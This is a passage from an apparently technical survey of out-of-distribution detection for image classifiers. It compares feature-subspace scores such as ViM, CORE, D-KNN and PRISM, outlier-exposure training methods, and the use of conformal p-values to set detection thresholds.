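ViM easily detects (8, −2), but it misses (0, 0), which energy alone would catch. Compared with a training cat, the weak logits at (0, 0) raise the sum by 5.3, but the lack of a residual lowers it by 6. Because ViM adds the two scores, an unusually low value on one can cancel a high value on the other. ViM does even worse on the far point (20, 20), which looks more normal than the training data on both scores.

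### ViM's results in 2022

Wang and colleagues tested ViM on BiT, a variant of ResNet trained on ImageNet-1K. They built one of the four OOD sets themselves. It is called OpenImage-O and contains 17,632 varied photographs that people checked one by one. ImageNet-O is Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues' collection of confidently misclassified images. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| OOD images | Energy | Residual | Mahalanobis | ViM |
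|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 84.77 | 80.58 | 83.10 | 91.54 |
| Textures | 81.09 | 97.66 | 97.33 | 98.92 |
| iNaturalist | 84.47 | 76.76 | 85.70 | 89.30 |
| ImageNet-O | 63.59 | 81.57 | 80.37 | 83.87 |
| Mean | 78.48 | 84.14 | 86.62 | 90.91 |

ViM beat both of its components on every set. The gain over the better component was largest on OpenImage-O, where both components worked moderately well, and smallest on textures, where the residual was already close to perfect. On iNaturalist, two other detectors beat ViM, and the better one reached 93.0%. The residuals on iNaturalist averaged 4.65, compared with 8.16 on textures, so they added less to the sum.

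ViM also had the highest mean AUROC on the study's five other networks, though sometimes by a small margin. On a vision transformer pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21k, it reached 96.2%, compared with 96.0% for the Mahalanobis distance and 94.9% for energy.

The team also multiplied α by factors from 0.2 to 3. Detection improved on some OOD sets with a larger α and on others with a smaller one, and leaving α unchanged was the best compromise. Changing the dimension of the principal subspace over a wide range made little difference.

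### Dividing by the logit score

Ling, Chang and colleagues, in *CADRef*, apply the logits to only part of the feature's deviation. They first compute the mean feature μ_c of the training images that the network assigns to each class. For a new input with predicted class c, the basic score is the relative error

‖x − μ_c‖₁ / ‖x‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. They call this score CARef. Their full method, CADRef, then splits the entries into two groups, depending on whether the deviation from μ_c raises or lowers the logit of the predicted class. It divides the error from the logit-raising entries by the input's own log-sum-exp, which is its energy with the sign reversed. It divides the other error by the average log-sum-exp of the training images, which only puts the two errors on a similar scale.

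The method splits the error because a large logit-raising deviation doesn't always indicate an OOD image. It can also come from an ID image that shows its class unusually clearly. Dividing by the log-sum-exp, which is high for such an image, shrinks its error. On a DenseNet-201 with scenes from the SUN collection as OOD data, the division raised the AUROC of the logit-raising part from 71.5% to 89.1%. The full method reached 89.2%, compared with 84.2% for CARef.

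The average benefit was much smaller. Over seven ImageNet networks, the mean AUROC was 87.7% for CARef, 88.2% for CADRef and 84.8% for ViM. Most of CADRef's lead over ViM therefore came from comparing features with class means rather than from how it uses the logits. On CIFAR-100, ViM scored higher than both, with 91.5% compared with 88.3% for CARef and 90.6% for CADRef.

### The direction of the residual

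ViM uses only the length of the residual. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, use its direction instead, and they define the residual differently. If w is the weight vector of the predicted class, they split the feature into a part along w and a part perpendicular to it:

x_∥ = (xᵀw / ‖w‖²) w and x_⊥ = x − x_∥

They average x_⊥ over the training images of each class c to get a typical direction m_c. A new input that the network assigns to class c then gets the score

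S(x) = std(E(x)) − std(cos(x_⊥, m_c))

where std subtracts a score's mean on ID training data and divides by its standard deviation. The cosine is 1 when the two directions agree and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Suppose w points along the first feature entry and training cats have features near (5, 2, 0). An OOD image with feature (5, −2, 0) has the same cat logit and an x_⊥ of the same length, but its cosine with m_c is −1 instead of 1. But the method only works if a class's residuals point in similar directions. In the cat and dog example, the residuals of the two cats are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), which average to zero, so m_c would be undefined.

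The table gives mean AUROC in percent over eight OOD sets for each network:

| Network and ID data | Energy | Direction only | CORE | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 80.3 | 75.3 | 82.1 | 80.3 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 77.2 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 78.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 82.0 | 84.3 | 86.7 | 82.4 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 79.3 | 82.3 | 84.3 | 77.4 |
| Swin-B, ImageNet | 84.0 | 88.2 | 90.7 | 89.6 |
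| Mean | 80.6 | 81.3 | 84.9 | 81.6 |

ViM did much worse here than in 2022, with a mean only one point above energy. Mahalanobis++ came closest to CORE, with a mean of 83.6%. On the ImageNet networks, the detectors had only about 13 training images per class, which hurts methods that store features or estimate large covariance matrices. With all the training data, CORE still led on those three networks, with a mean of 87.9% to Mahalanobis++'s 86.3%. On the two CIFAR-100 networks, COMBOOD, which combines a Mahalanobis distance with nearest neighbours, did better than CORE and reached 87.7% on ResNet-18.

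Perpendicular parts of a feature can still vary together, so coming from such parts doesn't make the two signals fail almost independently, contrary to what Yang and colleagues argue. Energy also depends on x_⊥ through the logits of most classes. Their measurements are better evidence that the failures are nearly independent. On ID data, the correlation between the two signals was at most 0.32 for four of the networks and 0.49 for the WideResNet. They attribute CORE's lower rank on the WideResNet to this higher correlation, but CORE's gain over the better of its two signals was largest on that network, at 3.6 points.

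Summing the two standardised scores gave a mean AUROC of 84.9%. Approximately taking the more suspicious of the two scores gave 83.8%, and taking the less suspicious one gave 82.7%. The sum probably did best because it can flag an input that is mildly unusual on both scores. Leaving out the standardisation lowered the mean to 82.1%, while any weight between 0.3 and 0.7 for energy kept it above 84%.

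### Neighbours in two subspaces

Standardisation matters most when one score varies much more than the other. Peng, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Semantic Hegemony*, argue that such an imbalance is why the k-nearest-neighbour test sometimes misses very simple images, such as handwritten digits. In a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-100, they measured about 490 times as much variance inside the principal subspace as outside it, which they attribute to neural collapse. Distances between features then depend almost entirely on the principal subspace.

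Suppose the distance from an ID feature to its neighbour is usually about 0.5 inside the principal subspace, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 0.02 outside it, with a standard deviation of 0.005. An OOD feature has the usual distance inside the subspace but a distance of 0.06 outside it. Its total distance is √(0.5² + 0.06²) ≈ 0.504, compared with 0.500 for a typical ID feature, and this difference is much smaller than the ordinary variation between ID features. Measured separately, the distance outside the subspace is eight standard deviations above its usual value.

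Their method, D-KNN, therefore runs two nearest-neighbour tests:

1. Divide the training features by their length, subtract the mean and find the principal subspace.
2. Split each feature into its projection and its residual. Add the mean back to each part and divide by length again, which gives two feature banks.
3. For a new input, compute the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour in each bank.
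4. Standardise the two distances using ID training data, then average them.

With handwritten digits (MNIST) as OOD data for the CIFAR-100 network, D-KNN lowered FPR95 to 2.3%, from 31.3% for ordinary k-NN. The energy score already had an FPR95 of 0.01% on the same images, so the digits were hard for k-NN in particular. The gain also depends on the network. With a DenseNet-101, D-KNN raised FPR95 on digits from 1.6% to 5.5%, although it lowered the mean over seven OOD sets from 23.4% to 17.6%.

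The results on ImageNet were mixed too. For a ResNet-50, mean FPR95 fell from 57.1% to 54.6%, mostly because of iNaturalist, where it fell from 62.6% to 47.0%. Plain k-NN was better on ImageNet-O, with an AUROC of 84.0% compared with 79.1%. k-NN was also slightly better on textures, which is surprising because textures usually have large residuals.

Peng and colleagues also added simulated sensor noise to CIFAR-100 images. For Gaussian noise, they highlight an improvement in AUROC from 79.7% with the softmax baseline to 94.9% with their method, but ordinary k-NN reached 93.4%.

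In their comparison on the CIFAR-100 WideResNet, ViM had a mean AUROC of 67.6%, while k-NN had 91.5% and D-KNN 93.7%. This is weak evidence about ViM in general. With a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100 and house numbers as OOD data, ViM had an AUROC of 56.3% in Peng and colleagues' tests and 93.6% in Ling and colleagues' tests. Different trained weights or a different subspace dimension could explain such a gap.

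D-KNN comes with a theorem that detection errors vanish as neural collapse becomes complete. The theorem assumes that the mean score of OOD inputs exceeds that of ID inputs by at least a fixed Δ > 0, while the standard deviation σ of the ID scores shrinks to zero. Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a value can fall far from its mean, then bounds the false alarm rate by 4σ²/Δ². But the theorem doesn't justify assuming the separation Δ, which is what a detector has to achieve. The proof also doesn't bound the share of OOD inputs that the detector misses, which would require an assumption about how widely OOD scores vary.

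Standardisation shifts and rescales a score without changing how it ranks inputs, so it affects AUROC only when the detector adds the score to another. It also doesn't guarantee a false alarm rate, though some methods that combine p-values can.

### Several layers, one subspace

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, combine the residual with a Mahalanobis distance and collect features from several layers. Lee and colleagues had already used several layers, but their weights depended on the OOD data they fitted them to. The new method, PRISM, fits no layer weights:

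1. Take the activations of several layers spread over the depth of the network, and average each layer over all image positions.
2. Divide each layer's result by its length, so that no layer dominates, and join the results into one long vector.
3. Find the 512-dimensional principal subspace of these vectors.
4. Multiply the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean inside the subspace by the squared length of the residual.

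A product needs no scale like ViM's α, because multiplying either factor by a constant doesn't change the ranking. But a low value of one factor can offset a high value of the other. An input with twice the usual distance but half the usual squared residual gets the same score as a typical ID input.

With one fixed configuration, PRISM had a mean AUROC of 93.9% across benchmarks of natural, medical and industrial images, compared with 89.1% for Mahalanobis++. About three quarters of the difference came from the medical images (94.9% against 84.1%). On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, PRISM scored 90.0% and Mahalanobis++ scored 89.9%.

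Krumpl and colleagues also tested the two factors separately, averaging over several network designs for ImageNet and the industrial images. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Score on the joined layers | ImageNet | Medical | Industrial | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance only | 89.9 | 91.4 | 95.2 | 92.2 |
| Squared residual only | 76.4 | 95.7 | 93.8 | 88.6 |
| Product | 89.9 | 94.9 | 95.7 | 93.5 |

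The residual alone was best on medical images, and the distance alone matched the product on ImageNet. Multiplying them is mainly a safeguard when you don't know which one will work. Mahalanobis++ on the last layer averaged 88.4% on these benchmarks. Using several layers added about 3.8 points, and multiplying by the residual added another 1.3.

Results on near-OOD data are weaker than the averages. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, PRISM had a mean AUROC of 86.6%, which includes a perfect score on photographs from an industrial inspection line. With CIFAR-10 as OOD data, it reached 70.6%, below the softmax baseline's 78.5%. The earlier layers carry much information about colour, texture and image quality, which CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 share.

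### A signal for near-OOD inputs

Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, designed a score called PLUS for inputs that lie inside the training subspace and resemble their predicted class. They intend it to supplement other detectors. PLUS starts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each feature as a combination of a few directions from a large collection. Theirs has 6,144 directions and uses at most 32 for any one feature.

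For each class, PLUS selects the 16 directions with the highest average activity on that class's training images. It then computes the mean and covariance of the class's features within the subspace that these directions span. With 16 dimensions, a covariance matrix has only 136 distinct numbers, so each class can have its own, which would be impractical for a full feature. The signal z(x) is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the mean of the predicted class within this small subspace. The combined score is

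S(x) = std(A(x)) + 0.5 · std(z(x))

where A is the OOD score of any other detector. Here std uses the mean and standard deviation over ID validation images that the network classified correctly.

Shin and Kim added the signal to 18 detectors on seven ImageNet networks. AUROC on near-OOD data rose in all 126 cases. Some of the largest gains went to detectors that had been worse than chance, so the stronger detectors are more informative. The table gives AUROC in percent before and after adding the signal:

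| Detector and network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| ViM, ResNet-50 | 72.0 → 77.4 | 92.6 → 94.8 |
| ViM, ViT-B/16 | 77.0 → 79.9 | 92.9 → 93.2 |
| Mahalanobis++, ResNet-50 | 74.7 → 78.2 | 95.1 → 95.5 |
| Mahalanobis++, ViT-B/16 | 79.9 → 81.1 | 93.3 → 92.3 |

On far-OOD data, results improved in 321 of 378 combinations of detector, network and OOD set, and the largest drop was about 1.8 points. Many of the drops occurred on the Textures dataset. A close-up of a texture shows no object, and its feature deviates little within the 16 directions of its predicted class.

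Adding almost any second detector can help, so Shin and Kim also combined pairs of existing detectors for comparison. On ResNet-50, adding a second existing detector raised near-OOD AUROC by an average of 1.9 points, and adding PLUS raised it by 4.8. Adding PLUS to an already combined pair improved the result in all 714 cases they tried.

The choice of subspace matters, since 16 random directions gave no improvement over Mahalanobis++ alone. The sparse autoencoder matters less, because principal components computed separately for each class did slightly better on two of the three main networks and worse on ResNet-50.

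### When a second score helps

A simple model gives a rule of thumb for when adding two scores with equal weight helps. Suppose the scores are independent and normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 1 for both ID and OOD inputs. If OOD inputs average one unit higher on both scores, each score alone has an AUROC of 76%, and their sum has 84%. If the second score is pure noise, the sum has 69%, which is worse than the first score alone. The second score needs an AUROC of about 62% for the sum to match the first score alone. Correlation reduces the benefit, so the sum of two equally good scores with a correlation of 0.5 has an AUROC of 79%.

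Measurements of ViM and its two components fit this pattern. The first three rows of the table come from Ling and colleagues and use ImageNet as ID data. SSB-hard consists of classes that closely resemble ImageNet's. The last row comes from Krumpl and colleagues and uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100. All values are AUROC in percent.

| OOD images | Energy | Residual | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|
| NINCO | 72.4 | 70.5 | 81.7 |
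| SSB-hard | 67.0 | 57.1 | 68.8 |
| ImageNet-O | 50.3 | 76.4 | 74.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 79.2 | 44.6 | 74.4 |

On NINCO, the residual and energy were each moderately good, and combining them worked far better than using either alone. On ImageNet-O, energy was no better than guessing, so the combination did worse than the residual alone. This is partly because ImageNet-O was built to contain only images that a classifier confidently misclassified. With CIFAR-10 as OOD data, adding the residual made the result worse. CORE also did worse than energy alone on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 (77.4% compared with 79.2%).

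A model owner who has representative OOD examples could drop the harmful score or give it less weight. ID data alone doesn't show which score will fail. When no OOD examples are available, equal weights limit the harm from a failing score, but they reduce accuracy somewhat when one score would have been enough.

Combining the two components fails on SSB-hard for a different reason. Both are weak there, so no weighting of them could do well. PRISM's distance and residual did no better, with an AUROC of 68.8% on a ResNet-50, compared with 75.5% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Progress on such images has come from measuring something new about the feature, as Shin and Kim did. Even so, the best near-OOD average among their combinations on the three main networks was 81.6%, so the detector still misranks almost one in five pairs of in-distribution and OOD images.

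## Training the network to make the subspaces easier to separate

A post-hoc detector can only use the differences between ID and OOD inputs that the network's training happened to preserve. Other methods change the training so that ID and OOD features are farther apart. This requires at least some retraining, and most of the methods below also need a collection of outliers or a second network.

### One line for each class

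Zaeemzadeh, Bisagno and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Union of 1-Dimensional Subspaces*, trained networks to place the features of each class along a single line through the origin. The final layer measures the angle θ_c between the feature x and the weight vector of each class c, and computes the class probabilities as

p_c = exp|cos θ_c| / Σⱼ exp|cos θⱼ|

The cosine does not depend on the length of the feature, so the network can raise the probability of the right class only by turning the feature towards that class's line. The absolute value means that x and −x belong to the same line. The weight vectors stay fixed during training and are perpendicular to each other, which requires at least as many feature entries as classes.

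In the cat and dog example, the cats and dogs lie at opposite ends of one diagonal, so this formula would treat them as a single class. The network would have to move them to separate lines, for example the cats to the first axis and the dogs to the second.

After training, the method finds the direction v_c that best fits the features of each class (their first singular vector). The OOD score is the smallest angle to any of these directions:

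S(x) = min_c arccos(|xᵀv_c| / ‖x‖)

About 98% of CIFAR-10 images were within 2° of a class line. If cats were that close to the first axis, the feature (8, −2) would stand out at 14° from it. Like k-NN, the test can't detect a feature that is unusual only in its length.

The argument for the method uses a bound on the error rate of the best possible test between two Gaussians. Suppose ID and OOD features have the same mean and are equally common. OOD features have a standard deviation of 1 in both of two directions, while ID features have 1 along their line and ε across it. The error rate is then at most

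½ · √(2ε / (1 + ε²))

This is 22% for ε = 0.1 and 2.2% for ε = 0.001, so thinner classes are easier to tell apart from OOD features. But the example keeps the spread of the OOD features fixed. In practice, the same network produces both ID and OOD features, so training that squeezes ID features onto a line may squeeze OOD features onto it too.

The experiments suggest that the lines alone help little. The full method repeats the angle test with 50 random variations of the trained weights and counts how often the angle is small. The table gives AUROC in percent for a network trained on CIFAR-10, with resized TinyImageNet images as OOD data:

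| Training | Original weights only | 50 variations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| One line per class | 95.9 | 98.5 |

Classification accuracy fell from 96.0% to 95.4%, and the full method has to run the network 50 times per image. The method was less successful on video. With 50 human actions as ID data and 51 others as OOD data, it reached an AUROC of 75.7%, compared with 66.0% for MSP.

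### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, instead showed the network examples of unfamiliar data during training. Their loss has two terms:

L = average of −log p_y(x) over ID images + λ · average of H(x′) over auxiliary outliers

H(x′) = −(1/C) Σ_c log p_c(x′)

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, where y is the correct class. The second term is smallest when the network gives an outlier the same probability for every class. With three classes, for example, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give H = 3.08, while three equal probabilities give the minimum of 1.10.

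Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned trained image classifiers with λ = 0.5. The outliers came from large photograph collections that didn't overlap with the OOD test sets. The average AUROC of MSP rose from 89.3% to 97.8% for CIFAR-10, from 73.1% to 87.9% for CIFAR-100, and from 66.5% to 90.6% for a scene classifier. A similar loss also reduced the likelihood reversal in generative models. For a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting images of house numbers rose from 15.8% to 75.8%.

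### Which outliers help

The auxiliary outliers don't have to look like the OOD inputs that arrive later. A house-number classifier trained with natural photographs as outliers became better at detecting emojis. But training on outliers that are too easy to recognise helps little. When Hendrycks and colleagues made outliers by adding noise to ID images, the network memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other OOD images.

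The variety of the outlier data matters more than its quantity. CIFAR-10, with its ten classes, hardly helped as outlier data for a CIFAR-100 classifier. When CIFAR-100 supplied the outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, detection improved as the number of outlier classes rose from 10 to 30, then levelled off. Cutting the 80-million-image collection to 50,000 images made almost no difference.

Yao, Han and colleagues (2024) offer a theoretical explanation in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)*. Suppose the ID images show cats and dogs, and all the outliers are cars. A detector that flags wheels and one that flags everything except animals both make no mistakes on the training data, but only the second would flag a chair. Training on more cars can't determine which one the network learns, but adding furniture to the outliers rules out the wheel detector.

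Yao and colleagues prove that more varied outliers can only lower their upper bound on the detection error, though lowering that bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. The proof assumes that the auxiliary outliers are a subset of the OOD inputs the detector might meet. Their method, diverseMix, creates more variety by blending pairs of outlier images.

Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure helped on most semantic-shift benchmarks but not on handwritten digits. They also found that it reduced classification accuracy, including under covariate shift.

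### RecOE: one subspace for ID data and another for outliers

Outlier exposure acts on the class probabilities. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the outliers to shape the features as well. Its method, RecOE, learns two subspaces of dimension k, an ID subspace spanned by the columns of the matrix U_in and an outlier subspace spanned by the columns of U_aux. Within each matrix, the columns have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other.

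RecOE divides each feature by its length, then subtracts the mean of the ID features or of the outlier features, depending on the subspace. It then computes the squared length of the residual for each subspace, called E_in(x) for the ID subspace and E_aux(x) for the outlier subspace.

Three terms join the classification loss during fine-tuning:

1. The fitting term adds up E_in over ID images and E_aux over outliers, so each subspace learns to fit its own data.
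2. The separation term adds max(0, m − E_aux) for each ID image and max(0, m − E_in) for each outlier. It penalises a feature that lies too close to the other subspace, up to a margin m.
3. The orthogonality term, with a small weight, penalises overlap between the subspaces. It is the sum of the squared entries of U_inᵀU_aux.

The network and both subspaces change together, unlike in PCA, where the features are fixed. The OOD score compares the two residuals:

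S(x) = E_in(x) − E_aux(x)

Suppose the features have three entries, both means are zero, and the two subspaces are the first and second axes:

| Feature | E_in | E_aux | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0, 0.6), like the ID data | 0.36 | 1 | −0.64 |
| (0, 0.8, 0.6), like the outliers | 1 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| (0, 0, 1), like neither | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The third feature lies entirely outside the ID subspace, but it gets a lower OOD score than the second because it also lies outside the outlier subspace. The subtraction cancels the part of a feature that neither subspace contains.

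On CIFAR-10, with TinyImageNet as outliers, RecOE had a mean FPR95 of 4.4%. Ordinary outlier exposure had 13.8%, and the best earlier outlier method in the comparison, PFS, had 9.0%. Removing the separation term raised RecOE's FPR95 to 29.2%, while removing the orthogonality term raised it only to 4.8%.

For ImageNet-1K, the outliers came from ImageNet-21K, a larger dataset with many more classes. The table gives FPR95 in percent for a ResNet-50. VPC was the best earlier method that uses outliers on this benchmark, while Mahalanobis++ uses none.

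| OOD images | Mahalanobis++ | VPC | RecOE |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 50.2 | 43.5 | 7.9 |
| SUN | 66.2 | 60.2 | 30.7 |
| Places | 76.1 | 66.3 | 51.7 |
| Textures | 5.7 | 56.0 | 55.1 |
| Mean | 49.5 | 56.5 | 36.3 |

RecOE has by far the best mean, but on textures it is much worse than Mahalanobis++. The choice of outliers is a likely reason. ImageNet-21K and iNaturalist both contain many plants and animals, whereas a close-up of a texture resembles neither the ID images nor most of the outliers. The two subspaces span at most 1,024 of the 2,048 feature directions, so much of a texture's feature could lie outside both and cancel.

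The second subspace adds little, since a version with only the ID subspace had a mean FPR95 of 38.2%. Retraining the network matters more, since FPR95 was 46.8% when Shen and colleagues froze the network and learned only the subspaces. That was still slightly better than Mahalanobis++. Full fine-tuning on ImageNet took about five hours on two graphics cards.

On ImageNet, the margin also never stops the separation term from pushing features apart, though it is meant to do so once they are far enough from the other subspace. The margin is set to 5, but a squared residual can't exceed 4 after the features are divided by their length and a mean is subtracted.

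Shen and colleagues also tried outliers from the same source as the ID data, using 100 ImageNet classes as ID data and 800 others as outliers. RecOE had a better FPR95 than ordinary outlier exposure (63.6% compared with 69.2%) but a worse AUROC (80.8% compared with 85.8%).

### When all training images come from one domain

Most of the ID datasets so far contain many kinds of photograph, but a medical or industrial network may be trained on only one kind of image. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Feature Collapse*, trained a ResNet-50 to classify microscope images of colon tissue, then tested it on photographs of textures. With thresholds set to catch 95% of the textures, the energy score wrongly flagged 98.5% of the tissue images, while the Mahalanobis distance wrongly flagged 13.2%.

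The same group explains such failures in *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026). Every training image shows stained tissue, so recognising stained tissue doesn't help to tell the classes apart. The classification loss doesn't reward keeping that information, and penalties on large weights encourage the network to drop it. They call the result domain-sensitivity collapse.

A linear model shows the argument in its purest form. Let each input be v = y·a + s, where the label y is 1 or −1, a is the direction that separates the classes, and s is variation unrelated to the label. The network computes a feature Av, and training penalises the squared entries of the matrix A. Responding to directions perpendicular to a increases the penalty without improving classification, so the best A ignores them. For any shift δ perpendicular to a,

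A(v + δ) = Av

The shifted input has exactly the same feature as the original, so no score that uses only the feature can detect the shift.

Deep networks don't collapse this completely. Yang and colleagues measured the effective rank of the features, which is roughly the number of directions that share the variance. If qᵢ is the share of the variance along direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ)

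The effective rank is 4 when four directions have equal variance and 1 when there is a single direction. The colon network had six training classes, and its 2,048-entry features had an effective rank of 5.2. In six of eight single-domain collections, the effective rank was close to the number of classes, as neural collapse would predict. Yet in 28 of 30 tests on these six collections, OOD features had larger components outside the class subspace than ID features did. Some of the signal separating OOD from ID features therefore remained, which fits the better results of the Mahalanobis distance.

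Detection can also fail without low rank. A five-class network trained on photographs of rocks had an effective rank of 308, but using the Mahalanobis distance to catch 95% of images from other domains meant also flagging 44.2% of ID images, compared with 12.5% for colon tissue. The rock network had only 1,245 training images, which may explain part of its poor result.

### Learning from a general-purpose teacher

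To restore the missing directions, Yang and colleagues use DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels on a wide variety of images. It acts as a fixed teacher for the new network, the student:

1. Compute the teacher's feature for each training image and subtract the average over all training images.
2. Remove the part that lies in the span of the teacher's class means, and call the remainder r.
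3. Attach a small extra network h to the student, which predicts r from the student's feature x.
4. Train the student on the classification loss plus λ · (1 − cos(h(x), r)), with λ = 1.
5. Discard the teacher and h.

Teacher-guided training needs no outliers and adds no computation once the student is in use, although the teacher has to process every image during training. Because step 1 subtracts the average, r leaves out what all the tissue images have in common and describes how they differ in ways other than class. The method relies on features that track these differences to respond to a new domain as well.

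The table gives the percentage of ID images that a ResNet-50 detector flags as OOD when it detects 95% of the OOD images, averaged over the eight collections. This false alarm rate is different from FPR95. "Other domains" includes digits, textures and chest X-rays, while "new classes" are classes from the same domain that the researchers left out of training.

| Score | Other domains, ordinary → guided | New classes, ordinary → guided |
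|---|---|---|
| Energy | 52.7 → 41.7 | 73.9 → 67.5 |
| k-NN | 35.0 → 22.7 | 70.3 → 68.4 |
| ViM | 26.4 → 15.7 | 70.1 → 60.7 |
| Mahalanobis | 25.6 → 13.9 | 70.1 → 59.1 |
| Mahalanobis on the teacher's features | 1.1 | 81.2 |

Guided training improved every score in the table, but the student kept only part of the teacher's sensitivity to other domains. Classification accuracy rose by 7.7 points on rocks and 4.8 on food, but fell by 4.1 on yoga poses. When the student was also a DINOv2 network, the Mahalanobis figure for other domains changed only from 22.3% to 21.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that such a student has little to learn from a teacher with the same starting weights.

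Keeping the teacher after training improves detection of images from other domains. In the 2025 paper, Yang and colleagues first measure an image's nearest-neighbour distance in the teacher's features and flag the image if that distance exceeds that of 99% of the training images. An ordinary detector on the student then checks the rest. With k-NN as that detector, average AUROC on other domains rose from 91.1% to 99.2% over ten collections. On new classes it barely changed, at 75.8% compared with 76.1%.

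This filter requires running a second network on every input, and it wrongly flags about 1% of ID images before the ordinary detector runs. It is also sensitive to odd training images. The rock collection includes a marble countertop, and outliers like it raised the distance threshold so much that many images from other domains passed the filter.

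## Setting the threshold and controlling false alarms

AUROC measures how well a score ranks inputs, but a deployed detector needs a threshold to accept or flag each input as it arrives. The operator usually scores a set of ID examples and sets the threshold so that 95% of them fall below it, which should keep the false alarm rate near 5%. This rule requires only ID data, but it doesn't limit how many OOD inputs the detector misses. *ASAT* (Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak, 2025) reports that detectors with such thresholds accept between 32% and 91% of OOD inputs on the OpenOOD benchmark when CIFAR-10 is the ID data.

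### Why training examples give the wrong threshold

The threshold must be set on a calibration set, made up of examples that were not used to train the network or fit the detector, because training examples usually look more normal to the detector than new ID inputs. In the k-nearest-neighbour test, for example, every training feature is in the feature bank, so its nearest neighbour is itself, at a distance of zero.

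A Mahalanobis distance threshold set on training images can also flag too many new ID images. Suppose ID features have 512 entries and follow a single Gaussian, and the owner estimates its mean and covariance matrix from 5,000 training images. The squared distances of those images average 512, and 95% of them are below about 563. New images from the same Gaussian average 571, because errors in the estimated covariance matrix make them look farther away. A threshold of 563 would flag more than half of them instead of 5%. With 50,000 training images, the same rule would still flag about 7%. In a real network, the gap between training and new images can be wider, because neural collapse affects training features more than test features.

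### The share of alarms that are real

A false alarm rate of 5% doesn't mean that 95% of alarms are real. Take the detector from the earlier example, which catches 60% of OOD inputs and flags 5% of ID inputs. If 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, it raises about 500 false alarms for every 6 real ones, so only about 1.2% of its alarms are real. In general,

share of real alarms = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

where π is the base rate (the share of all inputs that are OOD), d is the share of OOD inputs that the detector catches, and a is the false alarm rate. The same detector gives very different results at other base rates:

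| Base rate | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100 | 10.8% |
| 1 in 10 | 57.1% |
| 1 in 2 | 92.3% |

If 1 in 1,000 inputs is out-of-distribution, a detector that catches 60% of them would need a false alarm rate of 0.06% for half of its alarms to be real.

Turning the score s of a single input into a probability that the input is OOD takes even more information. By Bayes' rule,

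P(OOD | s) = π f_OOD(s) / (π f_OOD(s) + (1 − π) f_ID(s))

where f_OOD and f_ID are the densities of the scores of OOD and ID inputs. A calibration set can supply f_ID. Before deployment, the owner usually knows neither π nor f_OOD, so most threshold methods only try to control the false alarm rate.

### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value compares the score of a new input x with the scores of n calibration examples:

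p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as S(x)) / (n + 1)

The detector flags an input x if its p-value, p(x), is at most α, the target false alarm rate. Suppose 3 of 99 calibration examples score at least as high as x. Then p(x) = (3 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 0.04, so a detector with a 5% target flags x.

The method assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration examples and the new ID input is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The new score is then equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1 scores. It gets a p-value of 5% or less only if it ranks in the top 5%, which happens with probability at most 5%. The added 1 counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that outscored every calibration example would have a p-value of zero, even though a new ID input does this with probability 1/(n + 1).

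The direction of the comparison depends on whether high or low scores indicate outliers. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2022) count the calibration scores at or below the new one, because their outliers have low scores. Novello and colleagues print the same inequality for scores that are high for OOD inputs, so the most unusual inputs would get the largest p-values. This looks like a misprint, since their later formulas use the correct direction.

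The guarantee holds for any network, score and score distribution, but it covers only false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores would also flag 5% of ID inputs, but it would catch only 5% of OOD inputs. No threshold can separate OOD inputs from ID inputs with similar scores. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which can fail, for example, when the calibration images come from one hospital and the new images from another, or when a robot's world model (a network that predicts what will happen next) has only a few recorded runs for calibration.

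### How much one calibration set can mislead

The 5% guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the owner might have drawn. The owner has only one, and its scores may be unusually low or high by chance.

With a 5% target and 999 calibration examples, the detector flags every input that scores above the 50th highest calibration score. In general it uses the ℓ-th highest, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. The realised false alarm rate is the share of all ID inputs that score above this threshold. If scores are continuous, this rate follows a known distribution:

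realised false alarm rate ~ Beta(ℓ, n + 1 − ℓ)

This follows because the shares of all ID inputs that outscore each of the n calibration examples are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The realised false alarm rate is the ℓ-th smallest of these shares, so it has this Beta distribution.

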